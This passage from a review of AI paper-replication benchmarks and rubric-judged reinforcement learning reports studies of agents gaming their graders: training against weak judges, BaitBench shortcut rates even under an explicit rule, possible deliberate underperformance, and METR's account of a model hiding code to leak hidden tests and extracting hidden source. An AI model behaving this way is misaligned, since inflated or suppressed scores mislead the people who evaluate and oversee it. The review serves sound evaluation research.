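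*PaperBenchX* (2026), a separate benchmark covering several scientific disciplines, provides some of the closest evidence for newer models. It reports a partial score and the share of its 93 tasks on which an agent scored above 90%. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, had the highest partial score, at 59.1%, but passed the 90% threshold on only 13 tasks (14%). Fable 5 had a partial score of 58.0% and passed the threshold on 11.8% of tasks.

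Fable 5 also scored 88.8% on Code-Dev in Qwen's test. The papers, rubrics and scaffolds differ, so the gap between 88.8% and 58.0% does not measure the effect of running the code. But *PaperBenchX* found that agents made substantial progress on modelling and execution and were much less reliable at reproducing the key results, which Code-Dev does not measure.

### What a score needs to state

Starace and colleagues ask researchers to report their setup and running times. To make two scores comparable, a report would need to state:

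- the variant, and which papers it covers
- the judge model and its settings, with any evidence of how well it agrees with human graders
- the agent's model, reasoning setting and scaffold, and whether another model ever took over (Qwen notes that this may have happened with Fable 5)
- the time limit and the GPU, both for the agent's attempt and for the rerun of its code
- the number of runs per paper and how much the scores varied
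- how the researchers enforced the list of forbidden websites, and how many attempts they disqualified

Anyone who runs the full benchmark should also publish separate scores for Code Development, Execution and Result Match. This requires no extra grading, because the judge has already graded every leaf. Readers could then compare the Code Development score with Code-Dev results from the same judge, and use the other two to see how much of the work ran and how many of the paper's results it matched.

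## Replica, where a rubric judge trains the agent

Falck and colleagues train an agent called Faraday on a judge's scores. Faraday tries to replicate a result several times, the judge scores each attempt against a rubric, and training makes the choices behind the better-scoring attempts more likely. The researchers work at Inherent, a start-up founded by former DeepMind researchers. The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* covers the company's first funding round.

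### One figure in one hour

Replica, released in August 2026, is a collection of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. Each task hides one results figure, and the agent has to regenerate it by rebuilding the experiment behind it. Gemini 2.5 Pro finds the plots and captions in a paper, and the software then permanently removes one plot from the PDF. The researchers inspected every task by hand, but near the end of training they still corrected the captions of 17% of the tasks.

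The agent gets the rest of the paper, the missing figure's caption, internet access, a seventh of an Nvidia H200 GPU and one hour. It must save its plot, its code and a write-up of what it did. It may not download the original paper or use code derived from it. Many of the original experiments would take far more than an hour. For those, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can and explain what it changed.

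The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers published between 1990 and 2026. The other 68, which Falck and colleagues kept for testing, come from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry and weather forecasting. Replicating a single figure takes much less work than replicating a whole PaperBench paper, so it is practical to run the tens of thousands of attempts that training requires.

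### A rubric written without the figure

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task, following a short set of general instructions. It doesn't see the hidden figure, because the researchers want the rubric to be about the paper's claim and not about details such as axis ranges. The judge does see the figure. It scores each attempt from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and averages them:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
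- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and computing power
- scientific integrity, meaning that the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat

One of the rubrics is for a 2002 paper on LSTMs, a type of neural network with a built-in memory. The paper compares ordinary LSTMs with a version that has extra "peephole" connections from the memory to three gates. On the rubric's third dimension, an agent gets 0 if it trains only one of the two versions, and 0.5 if it leaves out the connections to one of the gates. To get a 1, it has to build both versions properly and compare them at several settings, though it can do fewer runs than in the paper.

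The same rubric shows a drawback of hiding the figure. Claude inferred that the figure has a separate curve for each version, partly because another figure in the paper does. If that guess was wrong, an accurate copy of the figure could lose credit unless the judge noticed the mistake. The three rubrics printed in the paper also have no section on integrity, so the judge presumably relies on its general instructions to score it.

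| | PaperBench | Replica |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric writer | Engineers, with one of the paper's authors | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Criteria | 416 leaves on average | Five dimensions |
| Grades | Pass or fail | Any score from 0 to 1 |
| Weights | Set by hand | Equal |
| Evidence | Selected files, for one leaf at a time | The whole workspace, its history, a transcript of the attempt and the original figure |
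| Running code | A separate rerun before grading | The judge can run code itself |

The judge is the coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes and the same computing resources as the agent it grades. It can search for files itself, so it is less likely than PaperBench's judge to miss a badly named file. It can also rerun part of the code to check a suspicious result. The transcript may show that an agent drew a curve by hand after its experiment failed. But ten minutes is too short to repeat an hour-long experiment, and Falck and colleagues do not report how often the judge reruns anything.

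Replica's broad dimensions let the judge consider how the parts of an experiment depend on each other. If an agent tested the wrong method, the judge can lower its score for the claim as well as for the implementation, even when the curves look right. This is difficult in PaperBench because its leaves are graded separately. But a score of 0.6 for implementation is much harder to check than a failed leaf about one loss function, and averaging the scores still lets a good-looking figure offset a poor experiment.

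Machine-written rubrics are useful mainly because they are quick to produce. PaperBench's rubrics took weeks each, which would be impractical for 310 tasks. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, tested rubrics that language models wrote for replicating papers. Scores from the best method's rubrics agreed with scores from reference rubrics almost as well as a human baseline did. However, the rubrics were often too fine-grained, adapted poorly to different fields and tended to produce high scores. Replica's five dimensions avoid the first problem. The tendency towards high scores does less harm in training than in a benchmark because of how the training compares attempts.

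### From a score to a training signal

Faraday is based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that is small by the standards of 2026. It plans the experiments, leaves all the coding to Codex, and decides what to do with the results.

Falck and colleagues train it with a modified version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method of reinforcement learning. Each training step uses ten tasks, and the agent attempts each of them eight times. An attempt's advantage is its score compared with the others in its group:

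*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − (average score of the other seven attempts)

Training makes the model more likely to act as it did in an attempt with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage was negative. The 659 training steps included about 53,000 attempts, or roughly 27 rounds on every training task.

If the judge scores every attempt at a task 0.1 too high, the advantages stay the same, but errors that differ between attempts can change them. Suppose one attempt deserves 0.62 and the other seven average 0.60. If the judge gives it 0.57, its advantage changes from +0.02 to −0.03, and training discourages an attempt that was better than average. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that judge noise can reverse the sign of an advantage when the noise is about as large as the real gap between attempts.

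Averaging several gradings of the same attempt makes such reversals rarer. Let *q* be the standard deviation of real quality within a group of eight, *e* the standard deviation of the judge's random error and *m* the number of gradings averaged. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an attempt that is one standard deviation better than its group gets an advantage with the correct sign with probability

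Φ( √*m* × *q* / (*e* × √(7/8)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *q* and *e* are equal, a single grading gives the wrong sign about 14% of the time and an average of three gradings about 3% of the time.

To measure the noise, Falck and colleagues took 16 groups of eight attempts from late in the training and had two judges score every attempt eight times. One was the rubric judge, and the other was a baseline that used the same Codex model with the same general prompt for every task. The baseline needed eight gradings to reach the share of noise that the rubric judge reached with three. Its error variance, relative to the real differences between attempts, was therefore about 2.7 times the rubric judge's.

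For roughly the first three-quarters of Faraday's training steps, the reward was a single grading. From step 491, it was the average of three gradings per attempt. Averaging removes only random error, so any consistent bias in the judge's grades remains. Using different models as judges may not solve this either. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies rubric rewards outside replication, found that simply averaging two judges' scores worked no better than using the best single judge.

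The other change at step 491 was to how training spreads credit within an attempt. An attempt consists of many turns, in each of which Faraday writes something or uses a tool. With one advantage for all of them, a foolish turn in a successful attempt gets as much encouragement as the decision that made it succeed. The judge therefore also gives each turn *k* a weight *uₖ*. If *nₖ* is the number of tokens in the turn, the weights are rescaled so that

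Σ *uₖnₖ* = Σ *nₖ*

and each token's advantage is multiplied by its turn's weight. Take an attempt with one turn of 100 tokens and one of 300, and suppose the judge considers the first three times as important per token. The weights become 2 and 0.67, so the short turn counts for more but the total stays at 400.

The judge gave more weight to turns in the early and middle parts of an attempt and to turns that passed work to the coding agent. When Falck and colleagues restarted training from a late checkpoint without these turn weights, the average reward collapsed after about 50 steps, whereas it kept rising with them. This is good evidence that the turn weights stabilised training, but nobody compared them with an expert's view of which turns mattered.

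### Consistent with itself, less so with people

Falck and colleagues claim that their judge "reliably captures human taste". They tested this by asking 19 people, all with a PhD or studying for one, to rank six attempts at the same figure from best to worst. Four attempts came from different stages of Faraday's training, one from Claude Opus 4.8 and one from GPT-5.5 running in Codex. The participants did not know which was which, and they produced 76 rankings across ten tasks.

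The table shows average agreement on these tasks as Kendall's tau and as the share of attempt pairs that two rankings put in the same order.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two separate runs | 0.66 | 83% |
| Baseline judge, two separate runs | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a human | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Baseline judge and a human | 0.15 | about 58% |

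The rubric judge is clearly consistent, ranking the same attempts similarly each time. Its validity depends on whether that ranking reflects the quality of the replications, and the standard for quality here is expert opinion. The judge matched expert rankings only modestly better than chance, and it agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. Of the 15 pairs that six attempts form, the rubric judge put about 8.9 in the same order as a human, compared with about 8.6 for the baseline judge and 7.5 expected by chance.

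Participants sided with the rubric judge on 63% of the pairs that the two judges ranked in opposite orders, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.109).

The choice of tasks partly explains these low figures. From 131 suitable tasks, Falck and colleagues kept those on which both judges gave a wide spread of scores, then picked the ones where the judges disagreed most. When two judges rank a pair in opposite orders, a person can agree with only one of them, so choosing tasks with many such pairs pushes the judges' average agreement with people towards chance. Both judges would probably do better on ordinary tasks. This selection helps show which judge is better, but it leaves no estimate of how well the rubric judge does in general.

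Random error in the rankings also lowers agreement, and a standard correction can estimate how much. If the underlying scores are normally distributed, a tau of τ corresponds to an ordinary correlation of *r* = sin(πτ/2). The correlation between the judge's stable preferences and the views that the experts share is then roughly

*r*(judge, human) / √( *r*(judge, judge) × *r*(human, human) )

For the rubric judge this is 0.29 / √(0.86 × 0.45), or about 0.47, and for the baseline it is about 0.43. A value of 1 would mean that the judge and the experts had the same preferences and their judgments differed only because of noise. Ten unusual tasks are not enough for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the rubrics made the judge much more consistent without bringing its preferences much closer to the experts'.

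*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern when three models graded analyses of European human rights cases. The models were consistent with one another, but each model's scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average of three human graders' scores.

The tau of 0.66 may also overstate how consistent the whole method is. Replica uses one rubric per task, and the tau compares two runs of the judge, apparently without accounting for how results would change if Claude wrote a new rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) generated several rubrics for each of 45 difficult tasks and tested whether a misleading answer could exploit them. When Claude Opus wrote the rubrics, the answer could exploit some but not all of them for 27 of the tasks.

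The figures therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's. The rubric judge gives a less noisy reward than the baseline and is probably no worse at reflecting expert opinion. That is a good reason to prefer it for training, but it does not show that the judge reliably captures human taste.

### What Faraday gained

The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. The test result is more meaningful because Faraday had practised repeatedly on the training tasks. Three equally good agents would each come first about a third of the time, so both leads are substantial. Faraday's average margins on the test tasks were smaller, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

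Before training, the same Qwen model with the same tools did worse than every other agent in the comparison, so access to Codex does not explain the improvement. Better prompting did not close the gap either. Claude used the judge's feedback to rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds, but GPT-5.5's scores barely changed.

Falck and colleagues conclude that Faraday is a more rigorous scientist than its rivals, but its lead on the training tasks came from the depth of its experiments, its support for the paper's claims and the look of its figures. It was about level with Claude on faithful implementation and integrity, which are arguably closer to what people mean by rigour.

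Their other evidence for rigour comes from individual attempts. In one task, based on another figure from the LSTM paper, the network at first failed to learn. Faraday's coding agent started setting the network up by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the right answer with chosen starting values and extra training objectives, then selected a version that showed the desired result. This is a real difference in scientific practice, but the researchers looked for examples among the attempts where Faraday's lead was largest, so the examples do not show how often Faraday behaves this way.

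Another human study covered only cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points above both rivals. Eleven experts made 41 blind rankings and put Faraday first in 29 (71%). They preferred it to Claude in 80% and to GPT-5.5 in 88%, and all three results are significantly better than chance. Experts therefore usually agree with the judge when it gives Faraday a large lead. The study left out cases where the judge strongly preferred a rival or scored the agents similarly, so, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show whether people prefer Faraday's work on average.

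They also asked the researchers behind four of the original papers to comment on Faraday's replication of one of their figures. One thought the implementation followed an equation in the paper more closely, and another praised a "nice and clever toy task design". The researchers also called one experiment probably too easy, part of a write-up particularly bad and some of the code needlessly convoluted. The comments show where the work falls short, but they do not compare Faraday with other agents.

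### Why the gain needs outside confirmation

Suppose the judge gives higher scores to good experiments but also to long, confident write-ups. Training can then raise the score by improving the experiments, by making the write-ups longer and more confident, or both. Scores from the same judge cannot show how much of the gain came from each. Testing on new papers does not solve this, because the judge would still favor long, confident write-ups. Replica tested Faraday on papers that were new to it, but used the same judge that had trained it for hundreds of steps.

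If the estimated correlation of 0.47 held for typical attempts, choosing attempts that were one standard deviation better by the judge's stable preferences would improve them by only about half a standard deviation in the experts' view. Training may do better or worse than this selection because it changes how the agent works and can strengthen habits that only the judge rewards.

GPT-5.5 is also the model behind the judge, Faraday's coding tool and one of the two rivals. If the judge favoured GPT-5.5's code, Faraday and that rival would gain an advantage over Claude. Claude still scored higher than GPT-5.5, so any such bias is probably small.

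There is evidence from other tasks that the choice of judge affects the trained model. In *Judging the Judges*, models trained with the same rubrics but five different judges differed by up to 4.3 percentage points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. This spread was larger than the gain from training with the least effective judge.

Falck and colleagues also tried Faraday on two harder kinds of task, again relying on their own judge. With up to eight hours and eight large GPUs, Faraday beat Claude on five of eight tasks, but with one attempt each, this result could easily be luck. It also beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 invented tasks, for which Claude had altered the original paper and figure. Half of these tasks changed the paper's claim, usually to its opposite. One altered claim is that a correction step in a popular training algorithm is unnecessary, when the original figure showed that it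 matters. On such a task, a careful experiment may contradict the figure that the judge uses as a reference, so it is unclear what a high score means. Falck and colleagues caution that nobody has validated the judge on these tasks.

The most direct check would be to have experts rank attempts from randomly chosen test tasks without knowing which agent made them. Falck and colleagues call for a larger study of this kind. A different model could also regrade the test attempts with newly written rubrics. Faraday could also be tested on PaperBench, which uses human-written rubrics.

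### KLong and PaperBench

An earlier project did use PaperBench to test an agent trained with machine-written rubrics. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 106-billion-parameter model trained mainly to replicate papers. One agent collected papers from major machine learning conferences, and another used each paper and its official code to write a rubric tree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced thousands of replication attempts, and the researchers used rubric-based judge scores and quality checks to choose which ones KLong would imitate. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward was the judge's score on KLong's own attempts.

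Imitation raised the model's PaperBench score from 38.6% to 55.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.6%. Much of the first gain came from imitating Claude, which scored 69.8%. The experiment does not show how much the rubric-based filtering added. The 6.7-point gain from reinforcement learning is the closer parallel to Faraday.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the training judge to save money and to avoid training against PaperBench's official judge. They checked this substitute by grading three models in two ways.

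| Model | o3-mini with human-written rubrics | gpt-oss-120b with machine-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (235B) | 13.2 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 60.7 |

The ranking stayed the same, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that their grading is consistent with the original benchmark. But these models differ so much in quality that even a poor judge would probably rank them correctly. In training, the judge compares attempts by the same model, which are much closer in quality. All three scores were higher with the machine-written rubrics. This fits the bias that Hong and colleagues found, although the change of judge could also explain it.

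The PaperBench result is a more independent test than Faraday's because humans wrote the rubrics. It is still not fully independent, since the description of the training data does not mention excluding PaperBench's 20 papers, which come from one of the conferences that the agent searched. Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of reinforcement learning on benchmarks outside replication. The number of solved tasks rose from 304 to 314 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent fixes real software bugs and automatic tests check the fixes, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on a set of security tasks. These gains are small, but they do not depend on a rubric or a judge's opinion of the code.

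## What happens when agents are optimised against a rubric

When training raises an agent's score, as it did for Faraday and KLong, the agent may be replicating papers better, or it may only have learned to produce what the judge rewards. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task any better. It requires no intent to deceive, and it can happen without training when an agent tries several approaches within one attempt and keeps whichever scores best.

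A score can misrepresent a replication in four ways:

| What goes wrong | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks the task's rules | It copies code from the authors' repository | Too high |
| The agent benefits from a judge's mistake | The judge passes a leaf about six datasets, but the code tests only one | Too high |
| The rubric omits something that matters | The agent tunes its model on the test data, and no leaf covers this | Too high |
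| The agent deliberately underperforms | It leaves out experiments that it could have run | Too low |

These problems need different remedies. A more accurate judge cannot make up for a requirement missing from the rubric, and even a perfect rubric does not stop an agent from copying code.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

The best evidence on judges' mistakes comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks are medical and scientific questions with written answers, not paper replication, so there is no code to run or experiment to check. The training is similar to Replica's, however. It uses GRPO, and a model provides the reward by grading each answer against a rubric for that question.

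Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. For each subject they trained it twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, which was also KLong's training judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers with the same rubrics, but they did not use the panel's grades in training.

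With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising almost to the end, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close together.

To see where the scores diverged, the researchers looked every 25 training steps at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass. They calculated how many of these all three panel members rejected:

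exploitation rate = Σ *wᵢnᵢrᵢ* / Σ *wᵢnᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, *nᵢ* is 1 if the training judge passes it now but did not at the previous check, and *rᵢ* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
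| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate would be above zero even if the model had learned nothing, because an imperfect judge sometimes passes a new answer by mistake and the measure picks out those cases. The rate can also rise just because real improvements become rarer. The gap between the two scores is therefore clearer evidence of reward hacking. The medical models' results on HealthBench, which has rubrics written by physicians, also suggest reward hacking. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316.

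Testing the judges on ordinary answers would have given little warning of this. On a separate set of expert-graded answers, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, compared with 0.80 in both for GPT-OSS-120B. That gap is similar to the one between o1-mini and o3-mini on JudgeEval, yet GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B during training. A judge's F1 on ordinary submissions may be a poor predictor of how accurately it grades an agent trained to maximise its scores.

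In the same test, panel members scored 0.79 to 0.81 against the experts, no better than GPT-OSS-120B. So when the panel unanimously rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B passed, the panel may be wrong. This makes the 15–28% in the table less certain than the much larger effect with GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once with each combination of judge and subject, though two larger versions of the model showed the same rise in medicine with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

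### Which criteria the model exploited

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge passed a criterion that the panel unanimously rejected, and used language models to sort them by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted an answer on the right topic that did not make the required claim. These proportions hardly changed across judges, subjects or stages of training.

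The most common mistake, at 33% of all cases, was passing a criterion that required two things when the answer had only one. Replication rubrics contain many such criteria. For example, one PaperBench leaf criterion requires running a forecasting method in every setup, and a judge could pass it after finding only one or two of the setups in the log.

A stronger judge reduced the problem most. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They show the model the rubric, let it write an answer, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric:

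gap = log *P*(answer | question) − log *P*(answer | question, rubric)

The gap is an average over tokens and questions. It is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as it would if it could see the rubric. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training. The gap does not show which criteria the judge gets wrong, and nobody has tried it on agents that replicate papers.

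### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Even with the stronger judge, the medical model's answers got worse in ways that the rubrics mostly didn't cover. The panel compared answers from before and after training. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions, but without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

On seven-point scales, the panel rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The answers also became 2.8 times as long.

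The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors and unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. Training raised the share of criteria met for required content from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and they did not test the explanation by retraining the model with differently weighted rubrics.

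The comparison without the rubric was also not neutral, because the panel had instructions to count false claims and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. No doctors compared the answers. The exact size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but factual errors matter a great deal in medical advice, and the rubrics gave them little weight.

PaperBench's rubrics have a similar bias, because they don't penalise invented results or misleading READMEs. Replica grades integrity as one of five dimensions, but an attempt that scored 0 on it and 1 on the other four would still average 0.8.

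### Optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks

Agents also take shortcuts on tasks they haven't been trained on. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small data-analysis problems in which they repeatedly edited a program, ran it and kept the changes that improved its score. An automatic metric rather than a rubric produced the score. Each problem contained a shortcut that improved the score on a public test set but failed on hidden data.

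In one problem, several rows of data come from the same source, such as one user or device. The value to predict is

*y* = signal + source offset + noise

The signal depends on the measurements in each row and accounts for about 40% of the variation. The offset is a random number for each source and accounts for another 40%. The remaining 20% is noise. An agent that learns only the signal leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. It can get much closer to 20% by looking up earlier values from the same source, but this does not work on the hidden data, where all the sources are new.

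In another problem, the training data contains near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the labels are random, so an honest agent should report that there is nothing to learn. Agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs on the problem with shared sources, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with random labels.

Half of the runs included an extra rule against improving the score through duplicates, overlapping sources or other shortcuts specific to the benchmark.

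| Agent's model | Took the shortcut, no extra rule | Took the shortcut, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi K2.5's low rate is misleading, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments at all.

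It is debatable whether the agents without the extra rule were cheating. Their instructions asked for the best possible score and did not forbid looking up values from the same source. An example in the instructions listed a similar idea among past experiments, though the agent had discarded it. Agents with the rule lack this excuse, so their 54.0% is more worrying.

The rule often changed how agents described a shortcut but not what they submitted. In matched pairs of runs where the agent took the shortcut both times, it openly questioned the shortcut's validity in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% of runs with it.

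Agents seem more likely to reward hack on open-ended work. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found unprompted reward hacking in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% at narrowly defined ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged which BaitBench runs counted as reward hacking. They agreed on 93.6% of runs (kappa 0.87). Prasad and colleagues then had people label 31 runs, mostly difficult ones. On the 25 runs where everyone gave a clear verdict, each model matched the human label 19 times (76%).

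This sample was too small and too heavily weighted towards hard cases to estimate the judges' overall accuracy. The two judges gave the same verdict on 23 of the labelled runs, but the human label contradicted them on five of those, so in hard cases agreement between judges is weak evidence that a verdict is correct. The judges also had two kinds of help that a replication judge usually lacks: instructions that described the shortcut in each problem, and the score on the hidden data.

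### What PaperBench's defences can catch

To guard PaperBench against gaming, Starace and colleagues hide the rubric from the agent, rerun its code on a fresh machine and search its logs for forbidden websites.

Hiding the rubric from a model can lower its score considerably. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed their untrained model the rubric for each medical question, the panel gave it 0.75, which was higher than the model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored at any point without seeing the rubric.

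Keeping the rubric secret offers little protection once the judge's score is used as a training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues' models never saw the rubrics during training, but they still learned by trial and error what the judge would accept. PaperBench is public, so newer models may also have seen its rubrics in their training data.

A script can still write the paper's numbers into a new file during the rerun. The judge is not given the source code when it grades Result Match leaves, so such a file could pass unless the documentation, the log or reproduce.sh showed that the numbers were copied. The rerun also repeats any flaw in the experiment, such as training on the test data.

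A text search checks the agent's logs for each paper's forbidden web addresses. A person then reads any matches, with a few lines of context, and decides whether the agent used the site. The 10 disqualified runs were 1.5% of the 646. This is a minimum, because the search cannot find copies of the code at unlisted addresses or code that the model memorised in training.

None of the three would detect deliberate underperformance. Starace and colleagues say agents may have incentives to underperform as well as to inflate their scores. They tested for neither and cannot rule out loopholes. Underperformance matters because AI companies use such scores to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

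In 2025, models that ended their attempts early usually said the task asked for only a partial replication, which was probably a misunderstanding of the task. A judge that sees only the submission cannot tell whether the model misunderstood the task, lacked the ability to finish it, or deliberately stopped.

### Auditing the rubric

Software developers can check their tests by planting known bugs in a program and counting how many the tests catch. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares rubrics to such tests but does not plant any faults.

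The idea would suit replication well. A researcher could take a submission that deserves full credit, swap the paper's loss function for another or let the model train on the test data, and have the judge grade it again. If a leaf covers the change and the judge still passes it, the judge has made a mistake. If no leaf covers the change, the rubric is incomplete. If a fatal error lowers the score by only one or two points, the weights are wrong or the rubric doesn't account for how later steps depend on earlier ones.

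*RubricCraft* looks for faults in a rubric by comparing attempts at the same task. Suppose two agents add the same totals to a spreadsheet, one as formulas and the other as fixed numbers. Only the formulas will update when someone edits the data, so a rubric that gives both the same score has missed this difference. A language model looks for such differences and revises the rubric.

Hasanbeig and colleagues applied this to rubrics for 259 spreadsheet tasks, using attempts by three models. The method changed 29 rubrics, including 20 that had passed a check based on a single attempt. AI reviewers examined 19 of those 20 changes and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. One kind of harmful change made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. This seriously limits the method's use for detecting reward hacking, because comparing attempts will not reveal a shortcut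 that every agent takes.

It also helps to know which kinds of fault to look for. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examines medical benchmarks using RIFT, a taxonomy of eight faults, some of which roughly match the four in *RubricCraft*.

| Fault in RIFT | Meaning | Closest fault in *RubricCraft* |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A criterion uses vague terms without a clear standard | Not checkable |
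| Non-atomic | A criterion bundles several requirements | None |
| Ungrounded | The judge must verify a fact without a source or method | Not checkable |
| Misaligned or rigid | A criterion demands something the task does not require | Unfair |
| Missing criteria | The rubric omits a requirement of the task | Incomplete |
| Hackable | An answer can score well without being much better | None |
| Low signal | Good and bad answers get similar scores | Does not discriminate |
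| Redundant | Several criteria reward the same thing | None |

Dixit and Hosseini measured how one of these faults, bundling, affects scores. They split each bundled criterion into equal parts and regraded the same answers. An answer that met one of four alternatives had earned full credit under an "at least one of" criterion, but only a quarter after the split. Scores on the affected medical conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores, because answers could now earn partial credit. The ranking of the models did not change.

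Splitting criteria would also prevent the judge's most common mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which was passing a whole criterion after finding only one of the two things it required. But an agent could then earn credit for meeting half of a requirement that is useless unless fully met.

Models are not yet reliable at finding these faults. Five model judges flagged from 1.6% to 41.9% of one benchmark's rubrics as hackable. They agreed poorly on which criteria or rubrics were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault, but they agreed well on whether an answer met a given criterion, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88. A model that applies rubrics consistently may therefore be little help in deciding whether a rubric is good.

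### Judging in hindsight

One argument for Replica's approach is that a judge reviewing a finished attempt is harder to game than a fixed metric. BaitBench gives this some support. Agents exploited the public score in most runs, and judges that could review the whole run often detected this. But those judges were checking for a known shortcut, and their verdicts did not affect the agents' training.

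Mahmoud and colleagues' results are evidence against a strong version of the argument. Their training judges also graded finished answers, and the model still learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes and the gaps in the rubrics. A judge that applies the same rubric for hundreds of training steps also becomes a fixed target.

Replica's judge has more evidence than theirs, including the transcript and the option of rerunning code. Its five broad dimensions may also catch problems that a long checklist misses, just as the panel detected a decline in quality when it graded without a rubric. These are good reasons to expect less gaming, but they do not show how much gaming remains. One test could be to have a panel of other models grade attempts from successive stages of Faraday's training and check whether its scores level off while the training judge's keep rising.

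### How cheating affects an estimate of ability

METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks involve software, not replication.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

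METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, but it also calculated an estimate that counts them as successes. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a third estimate that excludes them.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
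| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

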